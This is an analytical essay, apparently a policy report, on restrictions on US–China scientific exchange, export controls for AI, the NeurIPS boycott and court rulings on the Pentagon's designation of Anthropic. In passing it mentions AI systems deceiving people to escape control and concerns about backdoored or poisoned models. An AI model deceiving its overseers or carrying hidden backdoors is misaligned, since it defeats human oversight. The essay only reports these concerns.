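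These figures probably overstate the problem, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. The survey did not use a random sample, and people who felt strongly about the investigations had more reason to answer. Many respondents also had other reasons to feel unsafe. Of those asked about their fears, 67% worried about investigations and 65% about anti-Asian violence. And 89% of respondents still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

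Far fewer scientists left the United States than considered leaving. Xie and colleagues traced scientists' movements through the addresses on 2.3 million papers. By 2018 the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning to China each year was already three to five times its 2005–10 level, and by 2021 it was five to six times that level in most fields. The China Initiative may have sped up the rise, but China had also been offering good salaries and well-equipped laboratories for years. The returning scientists were still a very small share of those working in the United States.

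Losing even a few researchers can matter if they are unusually good. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced his return to China in 2019 and later headed an AI institute at Peking University. One case cannot show how common such moves are, but a count of departures gives an average researcher the same weight as the head of a leading laboratory.

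### Is joint AI research declining?

Counts of joint papers cover more of AI than the three comparisons, but they are weaker evidence about causes. The Wire China reported that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US–China collaboration in AI peaked in 2019 and that research networks were splitting into two clusters, one around each country.

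The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research trends, found a 3% increase in joint US–China AI articles in data from an earlier period. The two findings can both be true, because the number of joint papers can grow while their share of all AI papers shrinks. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 AI papers published in one year have authors from both countries. If the total then grows by 20% and the number of joint papers by 3%, the joint share falls from 10% to about 8.6%.

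The share can fall without scientists losing anything, because China now has many more AI researchers and an author in Beijing has more possible partners at home. In 2025 authors based in China led 40% of the articles published by the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American computing society, twice their share in 2020.

Joint work seems unusually valuable. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found that AI papers written jointly by researchers in China and the US had more impact than those the two countries produced apart (*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*). This may be partly because the best researchers find foreign partners most easily. If so, separating the two countries' researchers would do less damage than the difference in impact suggests.

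### The NeurIPS boycott

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main annual meetings for AI research. It received 21,575 papers in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to KrASIA. China overtook the United States that year in the number of papers presented.

The foundation that runs the conference is based in San Diego, so it must follow American sanctions law. On 23 March 2026 it published a handbook for that year's meeting in Sydney. In the handbook, the foundation said it could not provide "services" such as peer review and publication to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook also linked to a US Treasury search tool.

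That tool covers several lists with different legal effects. One names Chinese companies, including Huawei, whose shares Americans may not buy. That ban does not stop anyone from reviewing a paper by a Huawei engineer, but readers of the handbook understandably thought such papers were now forbidden.

On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers for the conference. Two days later the much larger China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced a boycott, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. CAST accused the conference of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", as quoted in The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Some researchers outside China also protested. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review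 papers although the rule did not affect her.

The foundation apologised on 27 March and replaced the link. NeurIPS (2026) blamed "miscommunication" with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The corrected policy still excludes organisations on the Treasury's main sanctions list, which includes about 873 Chinese entities according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

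The mistake lasted four days, but its effects continued. CAST withdrew funding for Chinese scientists to attend and decided not to count papers at the 2026 conference when it assessed their work, a decision it kept to after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared doing so might look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. CAST also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how they could become more competitive.

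By then Chinese institutions, no longer the American rule, were keeping scientists away. CAST could have ended its boycott when the foundation corrected the handbook, but it may have continued partly because boycotting the leading foreign conference helps Chinese ones. The 2026 programme should make the size of the effect clearer. If China's share of NeurIPS papers is lower than in 2025 and has not fallen at similar conferences, the boycott is the likely reason.

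### Why institutions restrict more than the law requires

The NeurIPS handbook is an example of over-compliance, in which an institution restricts more than the law requires. A conference risks a penalty if it publishes a forbidden paper, but it usually loses very little by rejecting a permitted one, because most of the harm falls on the author. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to interpret an unclear rule broadly.

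University administrators who are unsure about a project also often take the most cautious approach they can, according to *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, a Federation of American Scientists article by a former White House official for research security. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact" to be safe. All of his research was public, but he limited his contacts with colleagues in China.

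Clearer law can help protect scientific exchange. In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals get government permission before editing papers from countries under trade embargoes, including Iran and Cuba. The reversal let the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers continue to review and edit such papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. NeurIPS had similar protection for ordinary academic work but still published an overly restrictive rule. A clear legal exemption is therefore of limited use if institutions do not know about it or do not trust it.

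Chinese scientists got the mistake corrected within days partly because NeurIPS needs them. A country that supplies only a few papers has much less influence. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook should have explained whether the organisers had ever asked the Treasury for an exemption. Over-compliance may be most common where scientists have too little influence to complain effectively, and studies of large countries such as China will miss it.

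### Visas and travel

Visa restrictions can keep researchers apart without limiting what they publish. In 2018 the State Department shortened some visas for Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields. In May 2020 President Trump barred many graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the government linked to China's military. These rules kept some people out, but they may explain little of the wider decline. Flynn and colleagues cite earlier research that found no increase in student visa refusals for Chinese applicants. But refusal rates do not count people who decided not to apply or whose visas came too late.

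Germany, like the United States, has turned away Chinese researchers. In August 2026 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence met in Bremen. Researchers in China had submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total, and 669 people from China had registered, but far fewer seemed to be there. An Bo, one of the organisers, told the Chinese technology site Leiphone (*IJCAI 2026 复盘局*) that German visa officers in Guangzhou had refused many applicants.

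The Bremen figures also give a reason to doubt that the NeurIPS boycott will have a large effect. The China Computer Federation had lowered its rating of the Bremen conference, which makes papers there count for less in Chinese promotions, but Chinese scientists still submitted more papers than everyone else combined. But a lower rating probably deters less than a boycott, and some authors may have finished their papers before they heard about the change.

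China also limits its own researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing they would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them. In March 2026 Beijing reportedly stopped the founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country, according to ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily measure such limits because officials often give instructions in private and researchers who stay home may not explain why.

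These limits affect conversations more than papers. A Chinese researcher can still put a paper online, but is less likely to meet an American who has tried the same method and knows why it fails. Most of this loss doesn't appear in publication and citation counts, though some of it may show up years later as fewer joint projects.

### Other explanations for the decline

The pandemic is the most obvious other explanation. It closed laboratories and borders soon after the investigations began, and China kept its border largely closed until January 2023. A comparison with scientists who worked with other countries accounts for the pandemic's general effects, but not for the extra difficulty it caused in working with China.

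The timing suggests that the pandemic was not the only cause. Joint US–China papers began to fall in 2019, and fell more sharply than China's joint papers with the European Union, according to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022). Jia and colleagues also found the first effects in 2019, and their results hardly changed when they left out papers about COVID-19. But their data end in 2021, so most of the years they cover after the investigations were also pandemic years.

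China's research policy changed at the same time. Chinese scientists had long earned rewards for publishing in international journals, but in March 2020 the government stopped encouraging this. Chinese scientists might then have preferred domestic journals and partners even if relations with Washington had been good. The policy may explain part of the fall in joint papers after 2020, but it cannot explain why the fall began in 2019, and it does little to explain why American scientists of Chinese origin avoided federal grants.

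The change also looks smaller when all foreign partners are counted. *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health* found that the share of NIH-funded papers with an author based abroad rose from 30.1% in 2014 to 34.1% in 2018, then fell to 31.9% in 2023. American biomedical research is still highly international, even though many scientists have become wary of China.

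In AI, companies also withhold results to protect their profits. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish work that might help competitors. Google published the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, at NeurIPS in 2017, but it might now keep a similar discovery secret.

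Commercial secrecy may limit the exchange of useful AI knowledge more than any government rule does, because companies do much of the most advanced work. But it does not explain why university biologists stopped working with Chinese partners. It can also be hard to distinguish from security policy, because a company that wants to hide its methods from competitors can say it is hiding them from China. Gross points out that established firms may even benefit from compulsory secrecy if it holds back their rivals.

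### When exchange carries a real risk

None of the studies of US–China tension measures what the investigations prevented, and a count of papers would not show the benefit of stopping an important theft. Flynn and colleagues document large harms, but they also note that American policy was partly a response to real espionage and to Chinese pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology.

Much of the danger lies outside ordinary academic work. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Monitoring professors who write papers with Chinese colleagues would not have uncovered the alleged theft. Joint university projects can also be risky, for example if a partner hides ties to the Chinese military or the work involves unpublished designs.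 The risk is much smaller when both sides plan to publish everything, although they still share practical knowledge that doesn't appear in their papers.

The former official writing for the Federation of American Scientists accepts that some university research needs protection, but warns that excluding researchers may not protect their ideas, because a researcher who loses an American grant still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere. The article's best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The United States detained and deported him in the 1950s on suspicion of communist sympathies, and he went on to build China's missile programme.

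Qian's case is an extreme example of how badly an exclusion can go wrong. People remember it because of what he did afterwards, but nobody has a list of excluded scientists who would have leaked secrets if they had stayed. A fair comparison would require officials to follow everyone they excluded and a similar group they allowed to stay.

### AI safety research that rivals could share

Some scientific exchange could make both the United States and China safer. If a Chinese laboratory finds a reliable way to stop an AI system from deceiving its operators, Americans would benefit from developers in both countries using it. But safety research can also make a model more capable. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably would also be useful to an army.

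Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to separate safer topics for cooperation from more dangerous ones by considering whether working together would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. Two areas looked promising: verification, meaning ways for a country to check that another is keeping an agreement about AI, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for managing risks.

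Verification is a good subject for rivals to work on together because neither side would trust a system that the other had built alone. For instance, American and Chinese engineers could jointly design a way to count a chip's operations, and each side could check it for hidden weaknesses. This would carry some risk, because they would have to discuss some details of how secure chips work. But they could test the design on ordinary chips, without involving their most advanced models or hardware.

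Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share because the questions and scores could help attackers and spies, as with the NSA's benchmark. Without exchanging either, the two sides could still compare how they run such tests, how they isolate a model during them and what they do when a model fails. A blanket limit on contact with Chinese institutions could stop American researchers from having these conversations as well as the dangerous ones.

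## How can a restriction be tied to a specific purpose?

A ban on contact with Chinese institutions stops harmless conversations because officials have defined it by country rather than by danger. Officials can write a more specific restriction by identifying a harm, who might cause it and how the restricted item would help them, then covering only that route to the harm.

A government can tie a restriction to a specific purpose by naming the harm it is meant to prevent, for example that a foreign military laboratory could use a particular dataset to design a more contagious virus. A critic can then ask whether the laboratory already has the data, whether the data would help, and why the rule also applies to hospitals. If the justification is only that "AI is vital to national security", nobody could show that the rule goes too far.

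### The Corson conditions

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using research from American universities to build better weapons. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is usually called the Corson report. The panel saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a loss critical to national security. It was confident that equipment sales, spying and illegal trade had done more damage.

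The panel recommended leaving all university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
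4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel wanted research on both monoclonal antibodies and aerodynamics left open. Work on monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins that attach to a chosen target, was moving fast in 1982, but the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamics had obvious military uses but changed too slowly to give the Soviet Union a sudden advantage.

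The panel worried more about practical know-how than about published results. People usually learn how to manufacture an advanced product by working beside those who already do it, and they rarely learn enough from a paper. The panel therefore saw more danger in a foreign visitor who spent a long time on a sensitive project than in one who glanced at the equipment.

Some government-funded research might meet all four conditions without needing to be secret. The panel accepted two limits on such research. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working directly on the project. It could also ask to see a manuscript when the authors sent it to a publisher, and would then have 60 days to request, but not order, changes. The National Academies also wanted the government to count these restrictions regularly and not to apply export rules to such research.

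### The origin of the fundamental research exemption

In 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It drew on Corson's study but set a simpler rule. An agency that needs to control the results of federally funded fundamental research must classify them. If the agency does not classify them, nobody may restrict the research or its publication, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Agencies must consider classification before awarding a grant and review their grants periodically.

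NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research covers both basic and applied work, and the export regulations now use a similar definition for their exemption. The directive is presidential policy, so a later president could replace it, but the George W. Bush administration kept it. As national security adviser, Rice (2001) promised in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* that the directive would remain in effect while officials reviewed export controls.

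Classification rules tie secrecy to a particular harm. Even at the lowest level of classification, the official who classifies something must be able to "identify or describe" the damage that disclosure could cause. But the former White House official writing for the Federation of American Scientists points out that neither the NSF nor the National Institutes of Health has anyone with authority to classify new information as secret. They can refer a case to another agency, but the former official was told that this almost never happens. The two agencies that fund much of America's university research therefore cannot easily use the method the directive prescribes.

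The exemption also has a limit under the export regulations: research stops being "fundamental" if the scientists accept restrictions on the results for commercial or security reasons. A group that agrees to keep part of its work secret as a precaution may therefore bring that work under export controls.

### Foreign availability and other conditions in export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 applies to companies as well as universities. Under its *Statement of policy* in the U.S. Code, officials should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" to keep other countries from gaining military strength that would harm American security, or to significantly further U.S. foreign policy. They should focus on "core technologies" that could pose a serious threat.

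The Act has a separate process for emerging technologies, set out in section 4817, which FindLaw reproduces. Several departments together identify the technologies that are essential to national security, after giving the public a chance to comment. They must consider:

- how far other countries have developed the technology;
- how controls might affect its development in the United States;
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

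The State Department must also propose that international export-control groups adopt the same control. If a group has not done so within three years, American officials may decide whether security still justifies acting alone.

The Act requires officials to consider these factors but not to satisfy them, so a control may be legal even if it harms American research and other countries already have the technology. Corson's conditions are stricter, because a control that fails any one of them should not exist. Members of Congress questioned whether the Commerce Department had followed even the Act's process before its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

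Foreign availability, or whether a rival can get the item elsewhere, is the easiest factor for outsiders to check. The export statute that preceded the 2018 Act, reproduced by Justia, called foreign availability "a fundamental concern". The current Act states only that one country's controls on widely available items are generally less effective.

The comparison with foreign alternatives has to cover quantity as well as quality. A Chinese company that can buy 1,000 good domestic chips does not have a substitute for 100,000 from Nvidia. Quantity hardly matters for AI models, because one downloadable model can be copied without limit. Foreign availability therefore weakens the case for controlling models faster than the case for controlling chips. But officials still need to check whether foreign models have the particular ability they fear, since even a model as strong as Kimi K3 failed at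 the hardest attacks.

In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) applied the Act's three factors to AI and concluded that hardware controls brought limited benefits and many software controls would not work. She wanted any new controls to be narrow, but also wanted officials to keep reassessing AI because these conclusions could change.

### Necessity and proportionality

In human-rights law, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to share information across borders but allows limits that are necessary for national security. Under the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a limit is necessary only if it rests on a ground that the Covenant recognises, responds to a pressing need, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. The government must justify the limit, choose the least restrictive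 means that will achieve the aim, and use the limit for no other purpose.

The Siracusa Principles define national security narrowly, as protecting a nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. This definition could cover an AI-assisted attack on a country's power grid but would not cover a loss of market share in chips.

The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (Open Society Justice Initiative, 2013), known as the Tshwane Principles, concern information that governments hold. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres drafted them after consulting more than 500 experts. Under the principles, a government must show a "real and identifiable risk of significant harm" that outweighs the public interest in disclosure before it can withhold information. Protecting national security must be the "genuine purpose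 and primary impact" of the secrecy. The principles apply only by analogy to a scientist's unpublished paper, because it does not belong to the government. But it would be strange to require less evidence to stop a scientist from publishing than to withhold a government document.

Neither set of principles is a treaty, and although the Covenant is one, American courts do not enforce it directly and China has signed but not ratified it. The principles are still useful because they require officials to compare alternatives, which Corson's conditions do not. For example, if keeping a program private for three months would prevent the harm, a permanent ban on the paper describing it is unnecessary.

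### A method that halves the compute

Suppose a university group with an NSF grant finds a way to train an AI model with half the usual compute, and wants to publish the method and its code. Officials worry that China's military will use the method, so they apply Corson's conditions with China in place of the Soviet Union.

The method clearly meets the condition about speed. AI is developing fast, and a company could use the method in its next training run.

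The condition about military use is harder to apply. The method has no direct military use, but armies and civilians both train models, and a training method is arguably a production technique. On that reading, almost any paper about training would meet the condition, so it would not single out sensitive research. AI also weakens the panel's distinction between papers and know-how. If a paper comes with working code, a stranger may be able to use the method the same day, although training a very large model still takes practice.

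The method probably fails the condition about near-term military advantage. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so other improvements would halve it in a little under five months anyway. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, which imply a halving time of about two to seven and a half months. American developers could use the published method too, so China would not necessarily gain on them. American companies might even gain more, because they generally have more compute, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some efficiency improvements bring their full benefit only with a lot of it.

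But one halving could matter if China's military had just over half the compute it needed for a particular weapon. Officials who believed this would have to name the weapon and estimate how much compute the military has and how much the weapon requires.

This condition is hardest to apply to AI because small gains add up. *The Closing Window* warns that if efficiency keeps improving, people may eventually train catastrophically dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. On the assumptions used earlier for chip thresholds, a training run that takes about 32,000 H200 chips today would need one chip after the requirement had halved 15 times, which would take nearly six years at a sixfold annual gain. If each halving came from a different method, officials who judged the methods separately might approve all 15, because none alone would give a rival a significant advantage.

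The people most likely to benefit from the fifteenth halving would be terrorists or criminals with very few chips, while Corson's panel was thinking about a superpower. Officials could adapt the condition to cover such groups, but cumulative harm would be harder to cover, because a rule against any paper that brings the danger slightly closer would apply to much of computer science.

The condition about sources also needs adapting. When an American group discovers something, the United States is at first almost always the only source, so officials should ask how soon someone in China could find it too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop better algorithms, so chip controls may slow a rival's discoveries. But if a university had enough compute for the experiments, a large Chinese company probably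 does too, and it may already use something similar in secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers' own techniques could change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61.

The group should therefore be free to publish, because officials may restrict a technology only if it meets all four conditions. If officials disagreed about the military advantage and thought the method met every condition, they could impose at most the panel's 60-day review on the paper. Even that would be a serious delay in AI, because at the fastest estimated rate of progress, other improvements would halve the compute needed in about that time.

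The conditions work better for research with a narrower use. Suppose the group had built a program that breaks into the control systems of power stations. The military use would be direct, and officials could test whether foreign programs did the same. They could also consider a less restrictive measure, such as letting the group describe the weakness but withhold the attack code until the stations had made repairs.

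### How a purpose drifts

A restriction aimed at a specific danger can end up covering much more. The wording of H.R. 8315, a 2024 bill to let the government require licences for exporting AI systems, shows how this can happen. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 3, but it never became law.

As introduced, the U.S. Congress' *ENFORCE Act* (2024) gave three fairly specific examples of dangerous abilities: making it much easier to obtain weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and deceiving people to escape their control. But the Act's definition was much wider than these examples. It covered any system that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security and foreign policy. It also covered systems that someone "could foreseeably" modify to gain such abilities, and those expected to have them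 because they resembled other models.

This was only an interim definition. The Commerce Secretary would have had a year to write a final one, taking into account "technical and non-technical factors", and could have updated it whenever necessary. The bill did not require the final definition to keep the original three dangers. The bill's stated aim was to stop "foreign adversaries" from exploiting American AI, but its licensing power was not limited to exports to them.

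Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) warned that the interim definition could arguably cover most advanced AI. One example was image recognition, which helps doctors read scans and armies find targets. Deemed-export rules would have made a broad definition especially disruptive for universities, because in 2021 about 72% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences were foreign nationals. Brookings acknowledged that the Commerce Department might have used the power cautiously.

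The wording was broad because users can often remove a model's safeguards or train it further, so a definition limited to what a model does at release would miss some real dangers. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* suggested limiting controls to uses with an identifiable risk, such as targeting systems, or to the underlying models, and leaving ordinary applications unrestricted. Congress could also have made the three abilities a complete list and required officials to show by testing that a model, or a modified version of it, had one of them.

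Purposes also drift when officials combine security with economic aims. The Export Control Reform Act lists strengthening the defence industry among the purposes of export controls. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes export controls as supporting "national security, economic competitiveness, and innovation". These aims can conflict. The availability of a foreign substitute weakens the security case for an export control, but foreign competition is a common reason for a tariff. The 25% fee on chip sales to China also shows the difference, because it raises revenue without making the chips less useful to an army.

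Economic strength supports military strength, and Corson's panel used this as an argument for keeping research open. The panel accepted that a government might control technology for economic reasons, but wanted it to use a mechanism other than its list of militarily critical technologies. Critics could then judge each control by its own aim. A security restriction no longer serves mainly security if officials would keep it after the danger had passed because it still helped American companies.

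### Can rules for AI be narrow?

Defenders of broad rules argue that general-purpose technology does not divide neatly into safe and dangerous kinds. A model that is good at repairing software is usually good at finding flaws to attack, and no definition can cover one skill without the other. This is a strong objection to classifying whole models by purpose, but a weaker one to rules about who uses a model and for what. For instance, a government could require checks on customers who want help writing attack code and leave translation unrestricted. It can do this only while the developer controls access, so for an open-weight model the government must usually choose between allowing publication and preventing it.

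Narrow rules are also easier to evade, as Nvidia's redesigned chips and the rental of chips abroad showed. A government may need to widen its technical limits to close these gaps, but it can keep the same purpose. Extending a chip ban to rented chips serves the original aim if the new rule applies to the same dangerous users. The rule goes too far if it also makes every student who rents a chip prove their nationality.

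A government that states the purpose of a restriction can also reveal to a rival what it knows. Corson's panel observed that "the most important fact about a technology is probably its very existence", because other countries can start work on it with confidence once they know it is possible. If the United States banned publication of a training method and said the method helped submarines avoid detection, a foreign navy would learn what kind of method to look for.

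Even an unexplained ban reveals something, since a rival can guess that the banned item is valuable. A government can name only the type of harm, such as "attacks on military communications", and keep the vulnerable system secret. Outsiders could then object if the rule also covered medical research, though they could not judge the secret evidence.

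## Who can check a security claim independently?

When a government keeps its evidence secret, someone independent has to check it for everyone who cannot see it. An engineer can test the technical claim, for example whether a jailbreak lets people use an AI model to attack computer networks. A judge can decide whether the law allows the government's response and whether officials followed the required procedure. Both checks are necessary because a real flaw may not justify a ban on every foreign user, and officials can follow the law while being wrong about what a model can do.

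### Why American judges defer on export controls

Judges know less than officials about weapons and foreign spies, and they see defence and foreign policy as mainly the responsibility of the president and Congress. Cremean writes that American courts typically uphold export decisions because they think sensitive security questions need expert analysis. People accused under earlier export laws often argued that the rules were unconstitutionally vague, but they almost never won.

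The Export Control Reform Act makes a challenge even harder. It exempts the Commerce Department's work under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that made USTR explain its tariffs on Chinese goods. A company therefore cannot use that statute to argue that an export control is arbitrary, but it can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or acted "ultra vires", meaning clearly outside the powers Congress gave it. Legion LegalTech claimed that the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models exceeded those powers, but it dropped its suit before a judge ruled.

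FedEx tried both arguments. The department held the company responsible for any package containing a restricted item, even if FedEx did not know what was inside. FedEx replied that nobody could police so many packages. It lost in 2020 and again on appeal in 2022. The trial court held that a purely economic burden did not affect a fundamental right, so the rules only had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest, such as national security.

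That standard is easy to meet. A ban on all foreign use of an AI model is rationally related to security even if the model is no more dangerous than its competitors. A company that thought officials had ignored foreign availability would have to show that the officials had clearly broken the Act, not just that they had used poor judgement.

### Pentagon blacklists

Judges examine the evidence more closely when Congress has left ordinary review in place. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of Chinese military companies, which would have stopped Americans from buying its shares. Its reasons included Xiaomi's investment in AI and 5G networks and a Chinese state award to the company's founder.

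Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the ban that March. He observed that AI and 5G were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including some from an infant formula company. He did not need expertise in Chinese weapons to see that these facts proved very little. Two months later, the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi.

The drone maker DJI was less successful. In September 2025 Judge Paul Friedman rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons for listing it, but upheld the listing because DJI's technology had substantial military uses and the company had received recognition and support from the Chinese state. A government can therefore win even if it gets some of its facts wrong, as long as the rest satisfy the law.

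### Is Anthropic a supply-chain risk?

The Pentagon has also used such a label against an American AI company, Anthropic. On 3 March 2026, after Anthropic had refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Hegseth formally designated it a "supply chain risk". He relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

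In California, Judge Rita Lin examined the government's factual claims. The Pentagon's entire rationale was a four-page memo, which warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable it during a military operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot monitor, change or shut down a model once the model is on Pentagon systems. The government offered nothing to contradict this. It stopped relying on backdoor access and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a later version of Claude, but the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

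Lin also found serious faults in the procedure. The law requires the defense secretary to decide that no less intrusive measure would work, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth stated that none was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. Under Pentagon rules, the intelligence under secretary should have assessed the risk. Instead, Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the assessment one working day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

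On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She tested a technical security claim largely by asking for the documents, comparing their dates and letting the company answer.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court reviewed the designation under the other statute. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box". Lin had reasoned that Anthropic should not be singled out because all such models are hard to inspect, but Rao seemed to see that difficulty as a reason to trust the Pentagon's caution.

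The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national security work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
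| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulation of a system, whatever the motive |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won |

The statutes' wording explains part of the difference. But both definitions list sabotage and malicious interference, and Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the law before the D.C. Circuit was also meant for "nefarious actors" who work by deception. The majority read "manipulate" to mean simply arranging or controlling something skilfully. CCIA objects that this reading treats an openly stated contract term like a hidden attack.

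Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the armed forces face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy AI from another company, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason for giving Anthropic a label that Congress created to keep out saboteurs.

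On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

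### The emergency tariffs

The Supreme Court was less deferential in February 2026, when it struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to tax imports. The Federal Circuit had decided the year before that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The justices agreed, six to three, so they did not need to decide whether the emergencies were real.

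Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. Legion used this doctrine against the June order. If courts apply it to AI, officials may struggle to argue that an old rule about exporting "technology" covers everyone who asks a model a question.

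This kind of review stops working once Congress clearly grants the power. The Remote Access Security Act, for example, would settle much of the dispute over whether using a computer in another country counts as an export. A judge might then have no legal question left to decide, even if the danger officials described did not exist.

### The World Trade Organization's security exception

World Trade Organization rules let a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war and other emergencies in international relations. The United States and Russia argued that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies.

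In April 2019, in a case about Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory, a WTO panel held that it could determine for itself whether an emergency existed. A country may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must have a plausible connection to them. Russia still won because its relations with Ukraine had clearly been in a state of emergency since 2014.

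Plausibility is a low standard, but some security claims fail before a panel even considers whether they are plausible. In December 2022 other WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency of the required kind. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the US government blocked the appointment of new members. The rulings therefore never became binding. A panel can assess a security claim independently, but it cannot make a powerful country accept the result. Also in December 2022, China brought a complaint about American chip controls, and the United States answered that the WTO should not review national security.

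### Who can test a model?

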